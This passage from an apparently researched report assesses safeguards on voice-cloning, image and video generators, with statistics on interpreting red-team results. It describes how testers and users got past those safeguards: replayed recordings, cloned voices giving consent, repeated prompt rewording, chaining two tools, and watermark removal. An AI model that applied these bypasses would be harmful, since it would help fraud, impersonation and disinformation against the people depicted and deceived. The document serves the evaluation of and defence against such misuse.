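| Resemble AI | Audio recorded live, not uploaded | Testers easily got past it with a recording | $1 |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Harder to defeat, but possible with a cloned voice | Free |

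Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps to prevent misuse. NBC counted five companies with easily bypassed safeguards because it included Resemble AI. Descript did best, but a scammer could get past its consent check by cloning the voice with another product and having the clone give consent. Four other products in the test would make such a clone.

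Consumer Reports also checked what personal information customers had to provide. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and email address to open an account, Claburn reports. Those four were free. The other two charged very little, but even a small card payment might help an investigator begin to identify the customer.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study had a small sample and relied partly on information from the companies, not all of which responded. These limits matter less here than they would in a test of a filter, because a box that anyone can tick gives the same result every time, while measuring a filter takes many attempts.

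Resemble AI told NBC that it had "implemented robust safeguards" against deepfakes and voice impersonation. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* summarises the more specific measures listed by ElevenLabs, which screens customers, blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, and was adding signed C2PA metadata to its audio. These measures do little to protect a grandmother who gets a call from a clone of her grandson's voice. Her grandson isn't on a list of public figures, and she hears the voice by telephone without receiving the file that carries the metadata.

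The four companies with tick boxes must have known that a tick box doesn't verify anything, so they accepted the risk. Resemble AI's case is less clear. It had built a real check, and playing a recording is an obvious way to attack it, but the company may have overlooked the attack or decided that some protection was better than none.

In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested six voice tools by trying to create fake recordings of politicians spreading election lies. Value the Markets' *Tests find AI tools readily create election lies* reports that Speechify and PlayHT produced believable fakes in all 40 of their test runs. ElevenLabs did best and was the only tool to block imitations of British and American politicians, but it still imitated prominent politicians from the European Union.

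Speechify's gap was still open in July 2026. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for US regulators, describes tests of Speechify's free and paid products. The company now asked customers to read a script aloud before cloning a voice, a step Consumer Reports hadn't mentioned in 2025. But the software didn't check that the recording matched the script, and customers could upload a file instead. They then ticked the usual consent box.

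The students cloned a private person and a public figure without difficulty. They also found no working filter on what the voices could say. The product read out scripts based on several common scams, including a relative's plea for bail money. The students also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a recording of a speech and had the clone repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that told people not to vote.

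The complaint argues for legal action against Speechify, so it isn't a neutral assessment, but its central finding is easy to check and agrees with the two earlier tests. The script step might be an unfinished feature that nobody tested properly, or Speechify might have known that it didn't work. There is no longer any such doubt about the tick box, because Speechify kept it for more than a year after Consumer Reports had shown how little it did.

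### Election pictures

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) also tested image generators for election disinformation, and found that Midjourney, the worst of them, failed in 65% of runs. Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus had specific rules about election disinformation, but the companies failed to enforce them, and the tools produced misleading pictures of voters and ballots.

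The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, ran a broader test between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about elections in writing, even under pressure. But when asked to generate media, every tool produced convincing fakes, such as a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, or a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Companies had evidently trained their chatbots to argue against conspiracy theories without preventing the image tools from illustrating them.

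The researchers repeated the image tests in October. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real improvement at only one of the companies behind the six generators, OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the spring but now responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons. OpenAI confirms in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it now deliberately turns requests for images of election interference, or images that might discourage voting, into stylised illustrations. This is a sensible way to handle images whose harm depends on context, because a cartoon still works as commentary but makes poor evidence of a crime.

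ChatGPT also provides the best example of a fault that OpenAI's own testing missed. In the first round, one version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark labeling it as fictional, and wouldn't remove the mark. The faster version removed it on request. OpenAI evidently wanted the protection, since it had built it into one version, and by October it had fixed the fault. The overall results for Images 2.0 were nearly the same with and without the thinking mode, but an average over many kinds of image can easily hide a difference on one of them.

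Runway had a different fault, which only someone using it with another product would notice. When the researchers requested a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway produced the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which changed the mail back to ballots. Runway could reasonably have counted its own output as safe, as OpenAI did with harmless substitutes in its tests of Images 2.0. A developer that tests its product in isolation is therefore likely to miss the problem. OpenAI's cartoons might be vulnerable too, if another company's tool can make them look like photographs.

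In April, Meta AI refused to produce a fake executive order on postal voting, but in October it produced one, with some garbled text. A single changed answer could be chance. If the change was real, rerunning the old test cases after each update should have caught it.

Grok's reply to the researchers stated that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. If so, the developer's policy didn't prohibit the pictures Grok made, and testing against that policy wouldn't have flagged them. But a chatbot's description of its own rules can be wrong, so the reply is weak evidence. Ahmed argues that the policy should disallow election disinformation.

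Companies differ a good deal in how they restrict images of real people. Columbia Journalism Review describes a test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research group, prompted six image and video generators to place fifteen well-known people at a protest and found that the restrictions varied. The same picture might therefore be a safeguard failure in one product and acceptable in another.

### Candidates and front pages

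A few days after the Brennan Center praised OpenAI's improvement, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had illustrated false claims about candidates in the US midterms in 80% of cases. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI's new rule covers pictures of election interference and pictures that discourage voting, and an embarrassing fake picture of a candidate may be neither.

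It is unclear whether these pictures violated OpenAI's policy. OpenAI prohibits making or distributing campaign messages against a candidate at scale, and deceiving people about where an AI image came from. One picture made in a private chat doesn't clearly break either rule, but posting it as a real photograph would. As with the Sora bulletins, OpenAI seems to have left much of the problem to enforcement.

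Chatbots have also continued to produce fake news that appears to come from real outlets. In August 2026 the German fact-checking group CORRECTIV tried to get four chatbots to make pictures of social media posts that looked like those of genuine news sites. It used eight invented claims, including the German chancellor's resignation. PCW Plus' *Egyetlen AI chatboton kívül egyiknek sincs különösebb problémája az álhírgyártással* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot failed the test, while Meta AI resisted. Sood (2026), in *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles*, describes ChatGPT as the easiest to manipulate.

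By early December, OpenAI had not solved this problem. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) found that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders. OpenAI's testers may not have known about the problem in the summer, but CORRECTIV had since published a very similar fault. OpenAI may have accepted the fault, or may not have found a way to block fake front pages without also blocking parodies and film props.

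Meta AI's results show why one test is not enough to rank whole companies. It did best on CORRECTIV's fake posts in August but was one of two products that got worse in the Brennan Center's October rerun.

### Removing the label

If a product will make a false video, it matters whether viewers can tell where the video came from. NewsGuard used a free online tool to remove the visible watermark from a Sora 2 video in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur in its place. When NewsGuard asked OpenAI how easy the watermark was to remove, Felix didn't address the question. He pointed to the C2PA metadata in each file and to internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora.

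OpenAI almost certainly knew that people could remove the visible watermark and accepted that weakness. It had made the watermark move around the frame and kept other ways to identify a video, which would make little sense if it had considered the watermark secure. Its internal search tools are useful to its investigators, but someone who saw the clip on another platform couldn't use them.

Three months later, the watermarks were still easy to remove. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested whether chatbots could recognise Sora's videos without them. According to The Decoder, the researchers made 20 videos from false claims. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. ChatGPT's result is especially awkward because the same company also made Sora. The chatbots did much better when the watermark was present, which suggests they were mostly recognising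 the watermark itself.

By contrast, Gemini's images had a visible watermark when the Brennan Center tested them in the spring of 2026, but not in October. Google must have removed it deliberately, since a watermark doesn't disappear from every picture by accident. Google may have judged that an invisible watermark was enough, but an invisible one helps only if someone checks for it.

California now requires AI-generated images to carry digital labels, but Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots weren't looking for them. OpenAI has previewed a public website that checks a picture for its C2PA metadata and for the SynthID watermark, which can survive a screenshot. This partly fixes the weakness that NewsGuard found in Sora, but the site covers only pictures made with OpenAI's tools and helps only people who already suspect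 a picture and visit the site.

### Why outside tests stay small

Twenty claims is a small sample compared with the thousands of prompts in OpenAI's own evaluations. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* explains some of the reasons outside tests are small. Audits cost money, and because the outputs are largely random, an auditor needs a great many images. Many services also lack a developer interface, so testers can't automate the work.

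When testers use a developer interface, the company may object that they tested the wrong thing. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact used developer interfaces in 2026 to examine how chatbots answered questions about fake images and other false claims. OpenAI said that it took the examples seriously, but that Full Fact hadn't tested the ordinary ChatGPT experience. The objection is fair, since the two versions can have different safeguards. But it means outsiders must choose between a large test that the company can dismiss and a small one that they have to carry out by hand.

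A company could largely solve this by letting outsiders run automated tests on the consumer product. It also has figures that outsiders can't collect. Greene (2025) notes that OpenAI rejected over 250,000 requests for images of the main American candidates in the month before the 2024 election. This is good evidence that the filter blocked some requests and that many people wanted such pictures, but the figure doesn't include the requests that got through.

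## Records of real misuse

Testers choose in advance which abuses to look for. Reports of what people did with generative media tools give a rough check on those choices. Fraud, impersonation and disinformation are common in these reports, much as the threat models predict. The reports also describe harms that few published tests measure, such as damage to a private person's reputation. Many of the people responsible had no safeguard to get around.

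### What people did with the tools

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) classifies 191 cases of misuse that became public between January 2023 and March 2024. Researchers from Google DeepMind and two sister organisations found the cases with a tool that monitors millions of online sources and with keyword searches of the news. Two researchers independently labelled the tactics in each report, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. They usually had to infer the misuser's goal from context.

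The table shows how often the six most common tactics served the four most common goals. One case could involve several tactics.

| Tactic | Shaping opinion | Making money | Fraud | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 20 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| Mass-producing or spreading content | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Inventing a persona | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Faking evidence or events | 14 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
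| Sexual images of adults without consent | 1 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Altering or borrowing a person's likeness | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Impersonation was the most common tactic, and people used it about equally for fraud and for politics. It usually involved artificial speech or video, so testers have good reason to concentrate on cloned voices and fake video callers.

Marchal and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten cases exploited what the tools were built to do. The rest were attacks on the AI systems themselves, such as jailbreaks, and all but two of those came from researchers looking for weaknesses. The two exceptions were a program that artists use to spoil their pictures as training data and an uncensored chatbot offered to the public.

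Marchal and colleagues also conclude that most misuse took minimal technical expertise, but they give no percentage. The nine-in-ten figure refers to what people exploited, not their skill.

Red teamers spend much of their effort getting past safeguards, and these cases suggest that most abusers in 2023 didn't have to. However, someone who jailbreaks a product at home rarely makes the news, so such attacks were probably more common than these cases show. Safeguards have also become stricter since then, which gives abusers more reason to attack them.

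Some of the cases may not have broken any rule. Political campaigns flattered their own candidates with images they didn't disclose were AI-generated, and activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to lobby Congress. A tester who checks outputs against the developer's policy could approve all of these outputs.

### Harm to people whose voices are online

Press reports tend to miss people whose troubles aren't newsworthy. To include these people in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) combined 569 incidents from AI incident databases and two US agencies that collect fraud complaints with 2,221 Reddit discussions and 1,067 reports directly from people in the United States, including voice actors, internet personalities and political staff.

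The resulting taxonomy has 82 risks in six categories: privacy and data protection, authentication and security, information integrity, individual rights and labour, platform governance, and psychological and social harm. The total reflects how varied the risks are, not how common they are, and includes risks that people anticipated as well as those they had encountered.

In one incident, a high school athletic director used a clone of the principal's voice to attribute racist statements to him. No money was involved and the principal wasn't famous, so neither a fraud filter nor a list of protected celebrities would have helped him. Sharma and colleagues argue that such lesser-known people are often worse off than celebrities, who have lawyers and can get platforms to cooperate. If so, blocking the voices of public figures, as ElevenLabs does, leaves out the people who most need protection.

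Other harms don't involve a dishonest customer. People who recorded their voices for speech research years ago now find that those recordings expose them to new risks. A red team that imitates a scammer won't discover this, because the problem comes from how developers gather and reuse recordings.

### The Hong Kong meeting

One of the 191 cases in the DeepMind study is the fake video meeting that cost an international company HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) by deceiving a finance worker in Hong Kong. The engineering company Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim.

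According to the Hong Kong police, the worker first received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. But the people in the video meeting looked and sounded like real colleagues. The worker made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office. A police officer said he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices.

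This real crime provides some evidence of uplift. The same person distrusted a written message but then believed a fake video meeting, so the video probably made a difference. But this is only one case, and a telephone call might have worked too. Workers who saw through similar meetings also didn't make headlines.

Arup said the fraudsters hadn't compromised any of its internal systems, so a penetration test might have found nothing wrong. Police didn't publicly name the software the fraudsters used. It could have been a commercial product whose testers missed something, or a free program without safeguards, and the lesson for developers is different in each case.

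### Sora 2 after its launch

OpenAI released Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, and complaints about users' videos soon added to the results of outsiders' deliberate tests. Some users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate considered disrespectful. On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate announced that the company had paused depictions of King at the estate's request. Four days later, OpenAI expressed regret that Sora had generated the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent, and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

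Only Cranston's case was clearly a failure of the safeguards, because OpenAI required living people to opt in and he hadn't. OpenAI had chosen to allow historical figures, so the videos of King exposed a gap in the policy.

In November 2025, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, arguing that the company had rushed it out to beat competitors. OpenAI had described its launch as cautious, with restrictions that it would relax over time. The misuse shows that the precautions weren't enough, but not whether OpenAI rushed the release.

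OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, after six months of complaints about deepfakes. The complaints may have made the product less attractive to keep, but OpenAI didn't give misuse as the reason. It could plausibly have cut the service anyway, because generating video uses a great deal of scarce computing power.

### Grok's image tool

Grok is a chatbot that xAI developed and built into the social network X. Around the end of 2025, large numbers of users used it to turn photos of real people into sexual images. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Deepfakes, Prompting Investigations and Institutional Withdrawals* (2026) reports that the results included images of children, and that there were also attempts to unblur protected pictures of abuse survivors. Authorities in the United States and Britain opened investigations, and some institutions left X.

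The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to the Riverfront Times. That is roughly 270,000 a day. The estimate doesn't include how many people the images depicted or how many of those people had objected.

In early January, xAI limited image generation to paying users. Fortune reported that lawmakers and victims called the restriction "insulting" and "not effective". In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

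The following month, xAI sued one of its users. Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) reports that the user allegedly kept rewriting prompts until Grok stopped refusing and produced explicit material. Red teamers had used the same method on the first Sora. In its complaint, xAI said it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts in 2026 and made over 73,000 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children.

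xAI blames a user for defeating its safeguards, while critics say the lawsuit shifts responsibility away from the company for having safeguards he could defeat. Both explanations may be right about particular users. But users are unlikely to have produced 3 million images in 11 days by slowly and repeatedly rewriting their requests, which suggests that Grok complied with many of them fairly easily. The city of Baltimore is also suing xAI over a setting called "Spicy Mode".

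The abuse was also foreseeable, because Marchal and colleagues had already recorded people selling "undressing" services in 2023 and early 2024. xAI's testers could easily have thought to upload a photo of a clothed volunteer and ask the tool to remove the clothes. Either they didn't try this, or the company released the tool despite the result.

A class action against xAI includes a woman whose stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from her childhood photos. Filters should have blocked the first image, and if he used one account, monitoring should have caught him long before he reached 7,000.

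### Counting incidents

Press articles in August 2026 reported 821 deepfake attacks in the first half of the year. The figure comes from Resemble AI's *2026 Midyear Deepfake Threat Report*. The company's chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed (2026), refers readers of *The Deepfake Watchlist* to that report for the full methodology. Resemble AI sells both voice cloning and deepfake detection, and its live-recording check failed to stop Consumer Reports' testers.

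According to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*, Resemble AI drew on 1,760 news reports. Grok accounted for 87% of the files that researchers could trace to a particular tool, not 87% of the attacks, so the headline misreads the finding when it says Grok "was linked to most of them".

That percentage may depend almost entirely on one event. The attacks involved about 3.46 million files, and the 3 million images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate are 87% of that total. The match could be a coincidence, since Resemble AI calculated its percentage from traceable files only. If it isn't a coincidence, the percentage mainly reflects an estimate that covers 11 days, some of them in 2025.

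Resemble AI's counts have also been inconsistent. Its *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) gives 2,031 verified incidents for a single quarter, but *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) gives only 1,567 unique incidents for the entire year, out of 3,253 reported. The company may have removed duplicates in between. Compared with the 821 attacks of early 2026, the Q3 figure suggests that deepfakes declined steeply, while the 3,253 incidents reported over the year suggest that the rate hardly changed.

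Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* reports that a rival detection company, IdentifAI, counted 3,165 incidents in March 2026. That is nearly four times what Resemble AI found in six months, and almost a third of the 10,000 incidents that IdentifAI analysed for the period since 2020. Misuse may have surged that month, but IdentifAI may also have searched harder or counted each copy of a video separately.

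The companies agree more closely on proportions. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* puts political manipulation at 24.6% of IdentifAI's incidents. In late September 2026, Resemble AI's *Deepfake & Agentic AI Incident Database* held about 2,400 incidents, of which 19% were political disinformation. Damage to brands and reputations was the largest group at 33%, followed by fraud against consumers and companies at 26% and sexual images of adults or children at 22%.

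Readers can use these proportions to check what developers publish. For example, OpenAI's block rates for Sora 2 left out fraud and attacks on someone's reputation, which together make up more than half of the incidents in Resemble AI's records.

### Fraud losses

Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to imposter scams in 2024, up from about $2.7 billion in 2023, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. These totals don't isolate scams that used AI, though people often quote them in discussions of voice cloning. The commission classifies reports by type of scam, such as a false relative or a false official, and victims usually can't tell whether a voice was artificial. It would put the man who blamed a cold in 2020 in the same category as a caller with a perfect voice clone.

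The increase doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. Reported losses could have risen because scammers made more calls, chose richer victims or found faster ways to move money, or because more victims came forward. Many victims never report a loss, so the true total is higher, but nobody knows what fraction of the unreported cases involved a clone.

Some AI fraud also falls outside the category. Ahmed describes an Australian scam that combined real footage of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, with a cloned voice promising $40,000 a month. An American's loss to a similar advertisement might well be counted under investment scams. The Australian regulator put losses to scams impersonating the country's ten most recognisable public figures at A$7.4 million, but that total may include scams that didn't use deepfakes.

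The Albanese scam is also hard to test for. Ahmed notes that the usual advice to look for odd blinking or bad lip movements is meant for artificial faces, and the face in this scam was real. A company that sells only voices can't see the video its customers will add, and a video company may never see the clip.

Resemble AI tries to count AI losses directly, and its database lists $1.3 billion from 173 incidents with verified losses, an average of about $7.5 million. Cases like Hong Kong evidently affect the total far more than a grandmother's loss of $9,000. In its report on 2025, the company argues that the true toll is probably far greater because no financial damage was disclosed in more than 80% of incidents. That is surely right in part, but about three-quarters of the incidents in its database are political, sexual or reputational, and many of those would have caused no financial loss.

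### Tools that no developer tests

Some criminals sell deepfakes or the software to make them, a trade known as "deepfake as a service". *'Deepfake as a service' sees 39% spike in dark web conversations* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports growing interest in this trade on hidden criminal forums. These conversations don't necessarily lead to sales, and some may come from curious amateurs or police officers.

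The evidence that the tools exist is firmer. A May issue of Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) describes Haotian AI, Chinese-developed software that scammers use to create deepfakes in real time. Sellers whose customers are scammers have no reason to hire a red team to prevent scams, though they may carefully test whether the fakes are convincing.

North Korean workers have used live face-swapping to pass job interviews under stolen American identities. Ahmed, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that one group applied to more than 1,000 US companies in three months and got into at least eight. The group also used AI to write its applications and help answer interview questions. A chatbot company's testers could look for this kind of interview help, but they would have trouble telling these workers from honest applicants who are nervous about interviews.

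Apps that make nude images from ordinary photos are sold more openly. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that YouTube and X sent over 5.7 million users to such apps in about four months. According to Apple, the makers of one app, Kromix, added the forbidden features after it passed Apple's review. They also ran 32 advertisements on Meta's platforms before a journalist asked about them.

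Open-source tools are the hardest to control because people can run them on their own computers, without a filter or an account that anyone could ban. Shultz (2026) notes in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that people often make sexual deepfakes with programs they have downloaded, and that the trade moved out of sight after several large public sites closed. Developers can test an open-source model before publishing it, but they can't recall downloaded copies to fix problems that testers find later.

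Other companies can sometimes intervene where developers can't. Ahmed reports that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% after Taiwan required social media platforms to verify who was paying for financial advertisements. Some of the scammers may have moved to private messages, but verification works regardless of which tool made the video in an advertisement.

### What the records miss

Most of these counts are drawn from news coverage, so they reflect what journalists choose to report. Gibson (2026), in *Surge in election-related deepfakes*, reports that the privacy company Surfshark found 235 election deepfakes in press coverage from 46 countries. The United States accounted for 37% of them but has less than a tenth of those countries' combined population. American politics may attract more deepfakes, but more journalists also cover it, and a false video in a local language may never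 reach an international database.

It is also hard to judge severity from news coverage. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 examples from January 2025 to March 2026. It classed 46 as ones that could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as a financial loss or violence, and the other 66 as having little or no such potential. The sample wasn't exhaustive, so the proportions may not hold for AI falsehoods in general.

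Records of misuse may never include the most successful deceptions. Much of what is known about the North Korean workers comes from data leaked from their own machines, including emails and screen recordings. Without the leak, some of the employers might still believe these workers were ordinary employees.

Even when people notice an attack, they may not know whether it involved AI. After bomb threats closed schools in Georgia in August 2026, investigators described the messages only as "possibly generated by AI". People who maintain a database of AI misuse have to decide whether to include such a case, and they may be wrong either way.

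Tracing a fake to a particular tool is harder still. Grok is easy to identify because it is part of a public social network and some of its users leave its name on the result. A US congressman, for example, posted deepfakes of his opponent with the words "Made with Grok Imagine". Someone who makes the same video with downloaded software doesn't have to name the tool. Grok's 87% share of traceable files therefore probably overstates its share of all files, even if the count is accurate.

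Shultz avoided some of these biases by starting with a list of people instead of a collection of news stories. He searched for sexual deepfakes of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men depicted in or associated with them, about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. He could calculate these rates, which a count of news reports can't provide, because he knew how many people he had checked. His method still misses private images, and "associated with" may include some people whose names only appeared on a page.

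Developers could fill some of the gaps. Marchal and colleagues suggest a shared, anonymised collection of incidents, modelled on one the aviation industry uses for safety data. Companies already have some of the necessary figures. When xAI sued a user, for instance, it disclosed how many accounts it had suspended.

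## What a test result can and cannot prove

A single recording of GPT-4o answering a tester in an imitation of the tester's own voice was enough to prove that the model could do this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes this use of red teaming as an "existence proof". No number of normal recordings could have proved that the model would never do it. With enough of them, testers can estimate an upper limit on how often it happens, but only if they chose their trials at random, which red teamers almost never do.

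### Finding nothing

If a product fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises, and statisticians usually rule out any *p* that puts it below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

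Testers of the first Sora examined more than 15,000 outputs and found many problems. If they had instead run 15,000 random trials and found none, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.02%. A service that makes a million videos a day could still produce up to 200 harmful ones daily.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a drug study suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it, so the 10% limit after 30 trials with no occurrences mainly reflects how few trials there were.

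The rule of three can mislead when the trials aren't random, as with the invented voice-cloning company. All 300 of its repeat attacks failed, so the rule would put the attack success rate below 1%, but the hacker's new attack then worked 28% of the time.

Real red teamers also don't sample randomly. Sora's testers used each refusal to plan their next request, so their attempts weren't independent. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes testers with limited time who kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A set of 15,000 outputs could therefore include thousands of attempts at nudity and only 50 at fake bank announcements. Even if those 50 attempts were a random sample and none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate for fake bank announcements would be 6%.

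Testers also try much harder than ordinary customers to get something harmful, so the product probably fails more often in testing than in ordinary use. The main concern, though, is people such as scammers. To estimate how often they would succeed, a developer would need a random sample of their requests, and nobody has a complete list to draw from.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, offer a partial solution for software in general. They use reported faults to estimate the risk from unreported ones. The idea is that if users keep reporting faults that nobody else has reported, there are probably more to find. Suppose *n* users of a trial version each report a fault, and *s* of the faults appear in only one report. Then *s*/*n* estimates the chance that the next user will run into a fault that testing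 missed. With 1,000 reports and 30 faults reported only once, the estimate is 3%.

They describe *s*/*n* as an upper bound, but the bound holds only on average. In their simulation of a product with 20 equally common faults, the average estimate after 25 reports was 29%, just above the true average of 28%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples.

The method also needs reports from a fair sample of real users, with every encounter with a flaw counted. A red team's list of flaws won't work because it includes each flaw only once, so the estimate would always be 100%. A scammer who finds a gap in a filter has no reason to report it, so a company would have to look for this kind of misuse in its own account records.

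### Trying again

In OpenAI's test of Sora 2, the safeguards blocked 95.52% of the videos that contained forbidden political persuasion, so 4.48% got through. Someone whose first attempt fails can make another. If each attempt had an independent 4.48% chance, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0448)ᴷ,

which is 37% for ten attempts.

Independence is doubtful, though, because 4.48% is an average over requests that may differ greatly. The table shows three imaginary products with the same block rate, each facing an attacker who picks one request and repeats it.

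| Attempts | Every request has a 4.48% chance | One request in ten has a 44.8% chance, the rest have none | 4.48% of requests always work, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 13% | 8% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 4.5% |

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. With one try per request at the most predictable setting, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 tries per request at a more random setting, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

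If every request had the same 1.6% chance of working on each try, nearly all of them would have worked by then, so some requests were evidently more likely to work than others. Two models with the same score on one try also had different scores after repeated tries.

The automated grader matters a lot at this scale. A grader that wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000 could by itself mark about 63% of the requests as having produced a harmful one. Graders distort ordinary failure rates too. If the true failure rate is *a*, and the grader flags a share *c* of real failures and a share *f* of harmless outputs, the expected result, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* explains, is

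*c* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

If 1% of outputs are harmful, a grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs would flag about 2.9% of all outputs, nearly three times the true rate.

An attacker can also reword a request instead of repeating it. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a request's chance of getting a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An attacker who learns from each refusal, as Sora's testers did, might therefore do better than the 37% implied by treating attempts as independent.

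In NewsGuard's test of Sora 2, 11 of 20 false claims became videos on the first attempt, and 16 did after up to two rewordings. If every claim had a 55% chance on each of three independent attempts, we would expect about 18 to become videos. We would still see 16 or fewer about one time in ten, so the result is only weak evidence that some claims were harder than others.

For a result of 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 94%. That range accounts only for chance and assumes the 20 claims were a random sample of false claims. Rubinson and Chomnalez instead took the newest ones and left out those about named officials.

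OpenAI reports 95.52% without giving the number of videos in that category, so the figure may be less precise than it looks. It could come from as few as 67 videos, with 64 blocked, which would give a confidence interval of about 87% to 99%. With 1,000 videos, the interval would be about 94% to 97%.

The two companies' figures also measure different things, because NewsGuard allowed up to three tries and OpenAI counted one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* criticises a study with a larger gap in the number of tries. The study declared one attack on a language model better than another because it succeeded 89% of the time instead of 31%, but the first attack had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

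A developer can make repeated attempts less likely to succeed. If three blocked attempts led to a ban, the 37% in the independent case would fall to 13%, at least until the attacker opened another account. This is a good reason to test account monitoring along with the filters.

Testers can also try to measure rare failures directly. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe version of a model, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. They can estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed product.

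*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use a small test to forecast the risk across a much larger number of requests. The researchers estimate each request's chance of producing the harmful behaviour, instead of recording one pass or fail. A few requests with the highest chances often account for most of the danger, and those highest chances rise predictably as the number of requests grows. The researchers therefore fit a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

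A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is more useful than a clean test that seems to imply no risk. The forecast assumes that later requests will resemble the ones in the test, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to refusals. Both groups of researchers worked with text. A video company would have to generate the same clip many times, which would cost far more.

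### Videos that break no rule

A block rate is only as good as the testers' list of what is forbidden. Some lists include too much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts about politics, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

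Tobac's objection is that the lists leave out too much. Her argument on Science Friday has roughly these steps:

1. A video tool's rules mostly concern what a video shows, such as violence or a celebrity's face.
2. A video can follow all of these rules and still deceive people when someone posts it with a false description.
3. People who believe it may act on it and come to harm.
4. The deception takes place on social media, outside the tool.
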